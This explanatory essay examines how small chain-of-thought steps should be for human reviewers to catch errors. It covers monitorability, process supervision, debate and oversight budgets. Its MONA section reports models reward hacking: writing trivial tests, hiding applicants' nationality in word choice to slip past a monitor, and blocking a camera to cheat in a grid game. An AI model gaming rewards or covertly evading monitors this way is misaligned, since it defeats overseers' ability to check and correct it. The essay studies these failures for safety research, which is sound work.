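# How Small Should Reasoning Steps Be for Humans to Catch Errors?

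## What a reasoning step is and why its size matters

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a language model writes before it answers a question. Modern reasoning models routinely write one, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes. Because the text is in ordinary language, a person can read it and look for where the reasoning goes wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such reading a unique opportunity for AI safety. The paper is mainly concerned with catching an intent to misbehave, and it warns that the method misses some misbehavior and may prove fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

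Anyone who sets up such a check has to decide how much reasoning one step may contain. When a step is large, the reader sees only its start and end and must either trust or redo the reasoning in between. The reader can check a very small step almost at a glance, but has many more steps to read and can more easily lose track of whether they together answer the original question.

### Steps and elementary inferences

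A step is a stretch of reasoning that someone treats as one unit. It can be a clause, a sentence, a paragraph or, when a model operates software, an action. Researchers do not agree on where one step ends and the next begins. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) calls the definition "non-trivial" and finds that it varies with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research.

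A segmentation is a rule for cutting an existing trace into steps. *ConfSpec* (2026) cuts at blank lines. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) counts every sentence as a step, while *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) allows either a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *AbductionBench* (2026) keeps the model's own numbering or paragraphs where there are any, and otherwise cuts by meaning, making each step "one inferential move". Teachers of programming also have trouble defining a step. Dannath, Deriyeva and Paaßen observed in *What is a Step?* that nobody can tell in advance which sequence of edits to a student's code makes up a step.

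Most of these rules measure text, which is a poor measure of reasoning because a blank line can follow one subtraction or half a proof. A better unit is the elementary inference, the smallest move that a given reader would check separately, such as one multiplication or one unit conversion. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a reasoning step as something that takes in premises and produces an intermediate claim, and an elementary inference is the smallest step of this kind. Step size, or granularity, is the number of elementary inferences in one step, and a finer chain has smaller steps.

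The definition refers to a given reader because the size of a step depends on who is checking it. A carpenter knows that 60 inches make 5 feet and checks the conversion in one move, but a child doing long division may need two or three, so the same step is larger for the child.

Some steps contain no inference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) sorts steps into eight kinds taken from earlier research, plus a ninth for steps that are only formatting. The eight include computation, but also restating the problem, planning, recalling a fact and expressing doubt. A reader can call a multiplication false, but can only say that a plan looks unwise.

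For the same reason, a trace can get longer without its steps getting smaller. If a model computes something in one large step and then writes three paragraphs double-checking the result, the original step is still just as large. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) repeats a looser definition of granularity, the level of detail in a trace, which counts the extra verification as extra granularity.

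### One floor at three step sizes

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave undergraduates worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, most of which contained a planted error. One of the problems, slightly adapted here, shows how step size affects a reader. A floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile measures 6 inches. What is the area of the floor in square feet?

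The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 10 feet. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet. A reader who judges one operation at a time would count five elementary inferences. Suppose the model converts the width wrongly and gets 60 square feet. It could write this down in several ways. The middle row of the table counts each clause as a step.

| Size | What the model writes | Elementary inferences per step |
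|---|---|---|
| Coarse | "The area is 60 square feet." | 5 |
| Medium | "The width is 6 feet, the length 10 feet, so the area is 60." | 2, 2 and 1 |
| Fine | "10 × 6 = 60 inches; 60 ÷ 12 = 6 feet; 20 × 6 = 120 inches; 120 ÷ 12 = 10 feet; 6 × 10 = 60 square feet." | 1 each |

The coarse version gives the reader only a result. She can solve the problem herself, get 50 and reject the answer, but the chain does not help her do that or show her what went wrong. The model may have reached 60 by making a conversion error, or by stopping after it multiplied 10 by 6 and reporting the width in inches as the area.

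The medium version shows her the multiplication 6 × 10 = 60, which is correct, and a hurried reader will be satisfied with it. The error is in "the width is 6 feet". She can find it by redoing two operations that the model did not write out, or she can notice a mistake more quickly by comparing the length and width. The floor has twice as many tiles along its length as along its width, so the length must be double the width, but 10 is not double 6. She couldn't make this comparison with the coarse version, because it gives neither measurement.

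The fine version states "60 ÷ 12 = 6", which anyone who knows the twelve times table can see is false, even without having read the question. But the reader has to read five items to find the bad one. This hardly matters with five items, but it matters a good deal for hard questions, where Belkhiter and colleagues put the traces that models need at several thousand tokens. The fine version could also be split further, by stating its assumptions that a foot has 12 inches and that area is width times length. Splitting stops being useful once the reader would no longer judge the pieces separately.

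### What the model writes, what the reader sees and what the reader judges

People who argue about step size often mean different things by "step". The written step is the unit the model has to write out, the displayed step is the unit shown to the reader, and the judged step is the unit the reader gives a verdict on.

Zhou and colleagues varied how solutions were displayed while keeping the written reasoning and the form of the verdict the same. Each solution had four to seven written steps. Each student worked with only one display, which was plain text, highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, lines of pseudo-code, or a diagram of linked nodes. The student first judged the whole solution and, after rejecting one, named the faulty step. Students judged more accurately with the interactive displays than with plain text. This result concerns presentation and leaves open how small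 a model's written steps should be.

The reasoning shown to a reader can also be coarser than what the model wrote. Belkhiter and colleagues point out that many closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, give users a summary instead of the raw trace. *Conscious Data Contribution* includes an extreme example, a prompt for rewriting detailed reasoning as a rationale of at most 280 characters. A prompt like that might well reduce the fine version of the tile problem to something close to the medium version. The reader would then not see the false division, even though the model had written it.

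Splitting a finished text into smaller steps cannot reveal an inference that the model never wrote. For example, no way of splitting "the width is 6 feet" will produce "60 ÷ 12 = 6", because the text doesn't contain that calculation. To get it, someone has to make the model write it out.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) calls such omissions "thought leaps" and proposes an automatic method that finds them and writes the missing steps to repair training examples. For a reader looking for an error, the added steps are the method's reconstruction of the original model's reasoning. If they include 60 ÷ 12 = 5, they will contradict the next line and expose the mistake. But they could just as well contain a plausible derivation of 6 that the original model never used.

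Even the steps a model writes itself may not match the computation that produced its answer. A step is load-bearing if removing or changing it would change the answer, and some written steps may not be load-bearing.

Two ways of training a model also differ in which steps are judged. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on every step. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), process supervision therefore trains the model towards a chain of thought that humans endorse. The feedback often comes from a process reward model, which developers train to score each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an outcome reward model, which gives a single coarse signal for a whole chain.

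On the tile problem, outcome supervision would reject the answer of 60, and process supervision would reject the division step. If a second error had turned 6 × 10 into 50, outcome supervision would have approved the solution. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that such cases matter because one wrong intermediate step can do harm even when the final answer is correct, if people use the trace for debugging or teaching, or if a model acts on it with tools.

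### Local errors, drift and what counts as catching them

The false division is a local error, a mistake in a single inference. Drift is a departure from sound or intended reasoning that builds up over many steps, each acceptable by itself. Suppose that in the tile problem the model correctly finds 50 square feet, adds a tenth for breakage to get 55, rounds up to 60 because the tiles come in boxes that cover 10 square feet, and gives 60 as its answer. Each step makes sense for someone buying tiles, but the question was about the floor. Smaller steps would not help the reader much here, because she needs to compare the final answer with the question. The same thing happens more slowly in long traces. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes models that omit constraints, lose details of the case or change what variables mean as they go, until their reasoning no longer addresses the task.

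*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* uses "drift" differently, to mean a statistical quantity. Let π<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the model would answer correctly if made to answer at step t. Drift at step t is the expected change in π if the model continues for one more step. It can be positive, when more reasoning tends to improve the answer, and it does not depend on what a reader would accept.

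*When Thinking Drifts* (2025), a paper on models that answer questions about videos, uses "drift" to mean reasoning that reads well but rests on details the video does not contain. This fault may begin as a local error, a single invented detail, and a reader with only the text may be unable to find it at any step size.

The same paper calculates that if each step is correct with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, a chain of T steps is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)<sup>T</sup>, which is close to 1 − Tε when Tε is small. With a 1% chance of error per step, a chain of five steps is free of errors about 95% of the time and a chain of a hundred steps about 37% of the time. (The approximation fails at a hundred steps, where it gives zero.) Cutting the same trace into steps half the size doubles T but also roughly halves ε, so the chance that the trace is free of errors stays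 about the same. Larger steps are therefore not safer just because there are fewer of them, but step size does affect how easily a reader can find the errors.

Finding an error can mean detection, which is noticing that a chain contains an error, or localization, which is naming the step where it occurs. Zhou and colleagues measured both, and asked for the step partly because a student can reject a solution by luck. The reader who worked out 50 for herself detected the error in the coarse tile solution but did not localize it.

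Localization scores are hard to compare across step sizes. A blind guess is always right when the whole chain is one step, but only one time in five when there are five steps. Correct answers also differ in how far they narrow down the error. A reader who correctly points to "the width is 6 feet" still has two operations to check, while one who points to "60 ÷ 12 = 6" has only one. A fair comparison between coarse and fine chains would ask both readers for the elementary inference that failed. For drift, there may be no right answer. In the boxed tiles example, one reader could blame the allowance for breakage and another the final line, and neither would be clearly wrong.

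How to choose a step size depends on how error detection changes as steps shrink. Detection might improve gradually, with readers catching, hypothetically, 40% of errors at ten inferences per step, 50% at five and 60% at two. A phase change would be a step size at which detection jumps, for instance from 45% at five inferences to 85% at four. If such a size exists, a developer could simply find it and require it. Otherwise, each reduction in step size helps readers catch slightly more errors but gives them more to read, and someone has to decide how much reading the extra detection is worth.

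## Arguments for smaller steps and for larger ones

The case for small steps predates today's reasoning models. In 2022 Ought, the maker of the AI research assistant Elicit, published an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun that places machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome supervision to process supervision. Developers optimize an outcome-based system end to end, but build a process-based one by breaking the task down in a way humans can understand.

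Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer process to outcomes for two reasons. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce no outcomes in time to train on. And if a capable system learns from a measure of success, it will eventually find unwanted ways to raise that measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun also point out that people already trust some things because of how they are put together. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no results from very similar missions.

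### Ought's short tasks

Ought wants to build process-based systems by breaking long tasks into short ones that are "independently meaningful", an approach it calls factored cognition. In the essay's example, someone wondering whether to take iron supplements clarifies her question, searches for papers, asks the same few questions about each study, discards the studies that fail and summarizes the rest. People can demonstrate or grade each of these tasks, so developers can train a model on them without waiting to learn whether the supplements helped.

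This puts rough limits on step size. A step must be short enough for a person to judge without seeing the outcome, and large enough to mean something by itself. Steps within those limits can still differ greatly in size. A reader can often tell from the abstract whether a study was a randomized controlled trial, but deciding whether its risk of bias is acceptable could take her an afternoon with the methods section. The essay lists each as a single question and gives no test for whether to split the harder one again. It leaves the splitting to the designer or to the system itself.

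The steps may also change after someone has chosen them. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to take a system made of meaningful parts and train it end to end on some overall score. This improves the score, but soon nobody can interpret the parts separately. They hope process-based systems would reject such changes, but admit that this assumes a fairly clear line between parts with an understandable role and parts without one. One commenter on the essay doubted that a system's maintainers would enforce such a rule when they could get better results by dropping it.

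### Making the model write more

Prompting language models to work step by step had recently made them better at logic and mathematics. In *Externalized reasoning oversight* (2022), Lanham proposed also using the step-by-step text to catch reasoning that people would disapprove of, such as a plan to deceive them.

She set three conditions for this to work. Researchers need tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, by which she meant roughly that the model can't also do reasoning people would disapprove of without being detected. They need a way to create models that pass the tests. And people or automatic tools have to oversee the reasoning, either by blocking actions based on unacceptable reasoning or by training the model on human approval of its reasoning. Lanham warned that training on approval could lead a model to obscure its reasoning.

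One proposal for creating authentic reasoners would also make their written steps smaller. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers for every token it writes, and the number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before the next token. Lanham suggested using fewer layers, so that the model would have to put more of a long calculation into text. On the tile problem, a deep model might go straight from the tile counts to the area, while a sufficiently shallow one would have to write down the 60 inches first. She hoped that the longer chain would make up for the lost depth, and accepted that the idea would not be competitive otherwise. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* similarly looks for model designs that would keep reasoning in text, so that developers are less likely to move to "neuralese", reasoning in a model's internal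 activations that may be much harder to read.

Using fewer layers limits how much a model can compute between tokens, but it doesn't make the model write clearly. The model could work within that limit by writing terse notes that are no easier for a reader to check than one large step.

Ought welcomed Lanham's proposal in its reply and named one main difference. Lanham had left open whether developers would train the whole chain end to end. Ought ruled this out and wanted to break the reasoning into steps that do not share the larger context. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writing line 40 has access to the question, the previous 39 lines and its own internal processing of them, so it may use a conclusion it never wrote down. With Ought's approach, each step would receive only what other steps had passed to it. If the step that calculates the area of the floor gets only "5 feet"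 and "10 feet", the answer has to come from those two lengths. Ought expected this to enforce completeness and to make the written steps load-bearing, meaning causally responsible for the answer.

This protection covers only what passes between steps. A model could still do any amount of unwritten work within a step, so the protection weakens as steps get larger and disappears when the whole task is a single step.

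Isolating steps also makes drift harder to notice. In the boxed tiles example, a step that receives 55 square feet and an instruction to round up to whole boxes will correctly return 60. Nobody could tell from that step alone that the question was about the floor.

Another commenter on Lanham's post raised a problem that smaller steps would not solve. An AI system pursuing a large project might do great harm as a side effect without reasoning about people at all. No step would then contain a thought the overseer could disapprove of, so she would have to predict the harm herself. Lanham replied that she was trying to catch bad reasoning, and that many other failures would need other methods.

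### Optimizing within a step but not across steps

Some versions of process-based supervision allow very large steps. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes analyzes one that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Byrnes at first assumed that this version relied on limiting the hidden computation in each step, but after a long exchange with Karnofsky he concluded that it did not.

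In this version, the AI thinks, up to a time limit, without access to the internet or people. It then proposes an action, such as sending a particular email. Now and then, humans pause the system and judge how reasonable the proposal looks before anyone carries it out. Their judgment is the only training signal, and it applies only to what the AI did since its previous proposal.

Training can therefore reward any amount of clever planning within a step. Byrnes's example is five hours of brainstorming that nobody can see, followed by a proposed email. But training never rewards a proposal for what happened after the AI acted on it. If one email gained the AI influence that helped its next ten emails succeed, that success would not reinforce the original email. Byrnes agrees that this prevents one dangerous process, in which an AI grabs a little power unnoticed, does better as a result and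 learns to grab more.

He still worries about what happens inside the steps. An AI that learns to brainstorm well for hours is also learning to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors. The less hidden thinking a step contains, the less he worries. An hour with a scratchpad and a stored copy of the internet worries him more than a single pass through GPT-4's layers, which worries him more than a single pass through the much weaker GPT-2. He doesn't know where on this scale he would stop worrying. He also suspects that an AI limited to very little hidden thinking would be too weak to get much done.

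Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a very similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its expected total reward over the rest of a task. MONA trains the agent to choose, in state s, the action a that maximizes

r<sup>I</sup>(s, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s, a)

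Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can recognize in advance.

The method targets what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Like drift, such a strategy can get past a reader who judges each step separately.

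In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its programs scored well on those tests and badly on a separate set. When trained under MONA with the same rewards, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

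Another experiment comes close to testing Ought's idea of isolated steps. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the rewritten text.

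The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to signal nationality through its choice of words. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Her ratio of debt to income was described in the summary as very low when she was listed as Welsh, but when she was listed as English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model, which had scored about as well as it could without using nationality, showed no such drop.

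So an isolated step can receive a message that no reader would find in the text. Ought's other condition, that nobody trains the chain end to end, also seems necessary. Smaller steps would probably not have exposed the signal, because most sentences in the summary were defensible individually. A reader would have had to compare summaries of otherwise identical applications, as the researchers did.

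Farquhar and colleagues did not vary step length in these experiments. They define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. Each experiment had two steps, and in the programming task each step could run to 4,096 tokens. A person checking the reasoning might want to divide one of those steps into hundreds of smaller ones.

The researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of future steps that training takes into account, in a simple grid game. The agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera, but it could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Agents with a short horizon did the task as intended, while agents with a longer one learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some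 horizons still gave good performance without cheating.

The paper treats shortening the horizon as closely related to shrinking the steps. That may be right for an agent in training, because both limit how far ahead it can plan. But the horizon at which cheating starts to increase reward depends on how many moves the trick takes in this game, so it doesn't show whether human readers would suddenly start to catch errors at some step size. Even for agents, the relationship is not guaranteed. The appendix constructs a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

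Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They don't recommend making steps as small as possible. They suspect that several steps are harder to evaluate than one step of similar total length, because the agent can respond to what happens between steps.

### The cost of explaining every decision

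A commenter on Lanham's post called one drawback of putting reasoning into text the "legibility penalty". It arises because many decisions are easier to make than to justify. An experienced cook may know that a sauce needs more salt without being able to break that judgment into steps. *Limits to Legibility* argues that human mastery often works like this. It also suggests that people may reach a conclusion by one mental process and justify it by another. Someone may sincerely offer an argument she thought of only after reaching her conclusion, and refuting it may not affect the process that led her there.

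If models work in a similar way, the effect of requiring smaller steps depends on how the model reached its answer. When it has done a calculation, the extra steps may show the reader where it went wrong. But if it has relied on something more like a hunch, they may only give her a longer rationalization. She could find every line acceptable and still know little about why the model gave that answer.

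The same commenter thought the penalty would matter less for mathematical proofs and programming, where people can check the finished product however the author thought of it. Someone who replied agreed that the loss of competitiveness was the main concern, and expected a larger system trained end to end to win in the long run. Their one reason for hope was that much economically valuable work is already legible, partly because so many people work remotely. They thought a controller for a nuclear fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain itself in ordinary language, but that an AI could transform the economy without being good at controlling reactors.

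Byrnes expects auditing to be a much greater burden. He imagines an AI designing an airplane that proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be the right next step, but an auditor who has not followed the design would have trouble telling it from a thousand similar emails that would achieve nothing. Unless the auditor can identify the useful email, nothing would lead the AI to choose it over the others. In the worst case, Byrnes argues, the auditor would have to redo much of the project to judge one step. He cautions that his argument depends on a particular picture of how advanced AI will work and that he may have missed good counterarguments.

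The airplane example is a problem especially for small steps. A proposal to redesign the wing can include its reasons, but a single email makes sense only to someone who knows the redesign. Dividing the project into smaller steps gives the auditor shorter items to check, but each item depends on more context that she can't see.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method, MONA, sacrifices some performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later admired. A MONA agent would probably never find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. They argue that the agent could still outperform humans, since judging a plan is easier than producing one. They also prove that if the approval signal is based on the results an expert would be expected to achieve after each action, a perfectly optimized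 MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. However, they think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

### Arguments with no visible flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more fundamental obstacle in 2020 while studying debate, a way to supervise AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides who wins. If one side defends a false claim by breaking it into smaller claims, at least one of those must be false or fail to support the conclusion. The honest side can point to the flawed claim and ask for it to be broken down further, until the disagreement is small enough for the human to settle. This procedure fails against an obfuscated argument, which has so many plausible steps that even the honest side, which may know that the conclusion is wrong, can't find the flaw.

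A reader can sometimes tell that an argument contains an error without being able to locate it. Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and claims that the product is itself prime. As support, he divides the possible factors into a vast number of ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these assertions must be false. Standard tests can show, without finding a factor, that the product is not prime, so a reader can be confident that the argument is wrong. But to identify the false assertion, she would have to find a factor, and no known practical method can do that for a well-chosen number of this size.

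Smaller steps don't help a reader who can check only some of the steps and has no way to tell which one is likely to be false. If one of T steps is false, checking k of them gives her a k/T chance of finding it. Checking ten steps gives her a 10% chance if there are a hundred in total and a 1% chance if there are a thousand. If the smaller steps are also ten times quicker to check, she can check a hundred in the same time, and her chance is 10% again.

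This matters most for arguments that are too long to check completely. A reader can check all five fine steps of the tile problem, so she won't miss a flaw just because there are too many steps. With several thousand tokens of reasoning, she may have to choose what to check. Even without any intent to deceive, a model can produce a long argument whose weak point nobody can find.

Debate researchers have tried to restore the honest side's advantage. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debate protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. Their 2025 paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, addresses obfuscated arguments directly. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how probable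 each one is, and the prover then picks an estimate to dispute. An estimator that can't find the flaw can still express doubt by lowering its estimates a little across many claims.

The 2025 result assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that the main conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Long chains in which every step has to hold are not stable, because small doubts about many steps multiply into a large doubt about the whole. An argument supported by several separate lines of evidence can withstand much more doubt about its parts. The assumption therefore excludes many of the arguments that very small steps would produce, unless the writer also adds independent checks.

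The guarantee also applies to two trained systems that argue against each other while a human settles whatever they still dispute. A person reading one model's chain of thought has no opposing model to direct her attention, although developers could add one.

### Oversight on a budget

Buck Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) focuses on a less extreme case than an argument that nobody can fault. AI systems take a great many actions, and humans could understand any one of them by investigating it for long enough, but they don't have time to do this for all of them. Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, therefore wants to compare oversight methods by the quality they achieve for a given amount of human time.

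He thinks this matters because developers will have to set a budget for overseeing each action, and that budget will be tiny compared with the whole project's. He expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not far beyond human ability. Humans could probably expose a dangerous action by such a model if they spent the entire project's budget investigating it, but they could easily miss it if they spent only what they normally would on one action.

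This suggests choosing the step size that lets a reader catch the most errors in the time available. The best size can change with the time, even if the model and the reader stay the same. Someone with a whole day for one trace can redo the work inside fairly large steps. Someone who has to approve 200 actions in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and needs either steps she can check almost at a glance or a way to decide which ones to skip.

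The budget may change as models improve. Shlegeris notes that if larger models learn more from each example, developers might do best to collect far fewer human judgments and spend much more on each. He also distinguishes how many judgments people can make from how long each one takes to arrive. An agent that has to wait for approval before a risky action loses time at every check, so dividing its work into more separately approved steps could slow it down even if the total reading time stayed the same. He calls for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for example when people look for backdoors in code.

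A commenter questioned whether anyone can understand a single action, since there may be nothing to understand about a maze-solving AI's left turn apart from its plan for getting through the maze. A reply gave the example of an AI that submits a change to a program. To review the change, a person needs to know what it was for, how some of the surrounding code works and what the AI's tests check. She may also read the full record of what the AI did. She needs to judge how good the change is, but she doesn't need to know the best possible one. The discussion ended in partial agreement that to understand an action, people have to break the work into steps with specific aims, and may have to judge the breakdown as well.

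Any estimate of checking time should include the time needed to learn this background, which can be longer than the time spent on the steps themselves. Suppose a reader needs ten minutes to understand a project and ten seconds to check each of twenty steps. If she checks them all in order, she takes a little over 13 minutes. If twenty people each learn the background and check one step, they take almost three and a half hours in total. Ought would reply that a well-chosen step needs no background, which is true of 60 ÷ 12 but not of the email to the bolt supplier.

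## Why detection changes gradually with step size

A small calculation can show how limited reading time leads to a best step size. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris describes a trade-off between the quality of oversight and the human time it requires. The calculation applies this trade-off to step size, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any study.

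A chain contains 120 elementary inferences and one error, which is equally likely to be in any inference. Each step holds s inferences, so there are 120/s steps. The reader needs 10 seconds to orient herself in each step and 5 seconds for each inference. She reads in order and stops after 1,000 seconds. If she reads the step that contains the error, she catches it with probability e<sup>−0.1s</sup>, which is about 90% for a step of one inference and 30% for a step of twelve.

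### A reader with 1,000 seconds

Reading the whole chain takes (120/s) × (10 + 5s) = 1,200/s + 600 seconds. Judging the inferences takes 600 seconds at every step size. Starting new steps takes the other 1,200/s seconds, and this time increases as steps get smaller. The reader's chance of catching the error is the share of the chain she reads multiplied by e<sup>−0.1s</sup>.

| Inferences per step | Steps | Seconds to read everything | Share read in 1,000 seconds | Chance of catching the error if she reads its step | Detection |
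|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1,800 | 56% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 60 | 1,200 | 83% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 30 | 900 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 20 | 800 | 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 10 | 700 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Three inferences per step is best because it is the smallest step size at which she can finish. With smaller steps, she catches a larger share of the errors she reaches but reaches fewer errors.

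This optimum exists because of the time limit and the 10 seconds it takes to start each step. With no limit, a reader would read everything, and her detection would match the fifth column, which is highest for the smallest step. If starting a step took no time, she could read any version in 600 seconds and would again do best with the smallest steps.

The best step size is one inference with 1,800 seconds and two with 1,200. Below about 935 seconds, it stays between three and four inferences however little time the reader has. She can't finish the chain at that size, so cutting her time further reduces how much she reads by the same proportion at all nearby sizes.

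### Skimming and fatigue

A real reader who is short of time may skim the whole chain instead of stopping partway. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports evidence of this kind from patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. The paper treats this as a general consequence of cutting the time for each review.

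To account for skimming, the calculation needs a rule for how detection depends on time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses one from the theory of searching for lost objects. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>, where κ is the average time needed to find it, so each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before.

Suppose the reader follows this rule and spreads her 1,000 seconds evenly over the chain. Suppose also that κ is chosen for each step size so that reading at the original speed gives the original chance of catching the error. Her chance of catching it is then 0.73 with one inference per step, 0.76 with two, 0.74 with three, 0.71 with four, 0.63 with six and 0.40 with twelve. The best size is now two instead of three, but detection varies by only about five percentage points between sizes one and four. These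 figures assume that she can also shorten the 10 seconds she spends starting each step. If she can't, detection with very small steps is lower than shown here.

Fatigue lowers detection more when steps are small. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is fully reliable for a certain number of reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. If the original reader, who reads in order, starts to tire like this after 25 steps, her detection rate falls from 0.50 to 0.37 at one inference per step and from 0.74 to 0.70 at three, but hardly changes at four. If she starts to tire after only ten steps, four inferences per step becomes the best size, with a detection rate of 0.58. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers.

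So the advice to avoid both extremes holds up better than the advice to use exactly three inferences per step.

### Other models of how often to check

The closest published model concerns AI agents that carry out tasks such as filling a shopping cart. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate after which actions the agent should pause for the user's approval. With longer intervals between pauses, the user approves less often, but if something has gone wrong, she has to search through more actions and the agent has to redo more of them. The method works backwards from the end of the task to find the pauses that minimize total time.

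The 48 participants took an average of 229 seconds per task with these pauses and 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The average approval took 38% less time when participants had fewer recent actions to consider, which fits the assumption that larger units take longer to check. The pauses cut total time by about 29% for early errors but added 4.5% for late ones.

This model assumes that users always judge correctly, so the interval affects only how long the work takes. That assumption seems optimistic, because participants in a preliminary study with eight people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials.

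More frequent checks also add work when the checker is automatic. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that search for a solution while a checker scores their partial attempts every g steps, in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. The total computation used for checking is proportional to 1/g, just as the effort of starting steps is proportional to 1/s in the reader's calculation. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a strong model reached about 4% higher peak accuracy when the checker scored every third step instead of every step. A weaker model did best with a check at every step.

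In a search, more computing power generally favored less frequent checks, whereas more reading time favors smaller steps for a person. This is because a search can use the computation saved by checking less often to try more candidate solutions, but a person checking one finished chain has no other candidates to consider.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study steps between AI systems rather than steps of reasoning. They imagine a trusted AI overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and ask how many steps should separate the first overseer from the final system. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' chances of success. They measure ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In one example setting, the calculated chance of overall success is 15% with one step, 18% with two, 16% with three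 and 14% with four.

This scheme also has a best number of steps, but this time because each extra step is another chance to fail. The reader's calculation contains only one error, so she loses nothing by judging sound steps as long as she has time and doesn't reject them by mistake.

### Why there may be no phase change

The formula e<sup>−0.1s</sup> is smooth by assumption, so the results above are not evidence against a phase change. A better test is to assume that every error has a sharp threshold and check whether overall detection still changes gradually.

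Suppose each error has its own size k. A reader always catches it in steps of up to k inferences and never catches it in larger ones. An error with k = 5 is thus certain to be caught at five inferences per step and certain to be missed at six. Now suppose that the values of k are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 12. At step size s, the reader catches every error whose k is at least s, and their share of the total is

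(13 − s)/12

The share of errors the reader catches falls linearly as steps get larger, from 100% at one inference per step to 67% at five, 58% at six and 8% at twelve. Removing one inference from each step always adds the same 8.3 percentage points, so there is no step size at which detection suddenly improves, even though detection of each individual error is all or nothing.

Detection jumps when many errors share the same threshold. If every error had k = 5, detection would rise from zero to 100% when steps shrank from six inferences to five. If half the errors had k = 5 and the rest were spread evenly as before, the same change would raise detection from 29% to 83%.

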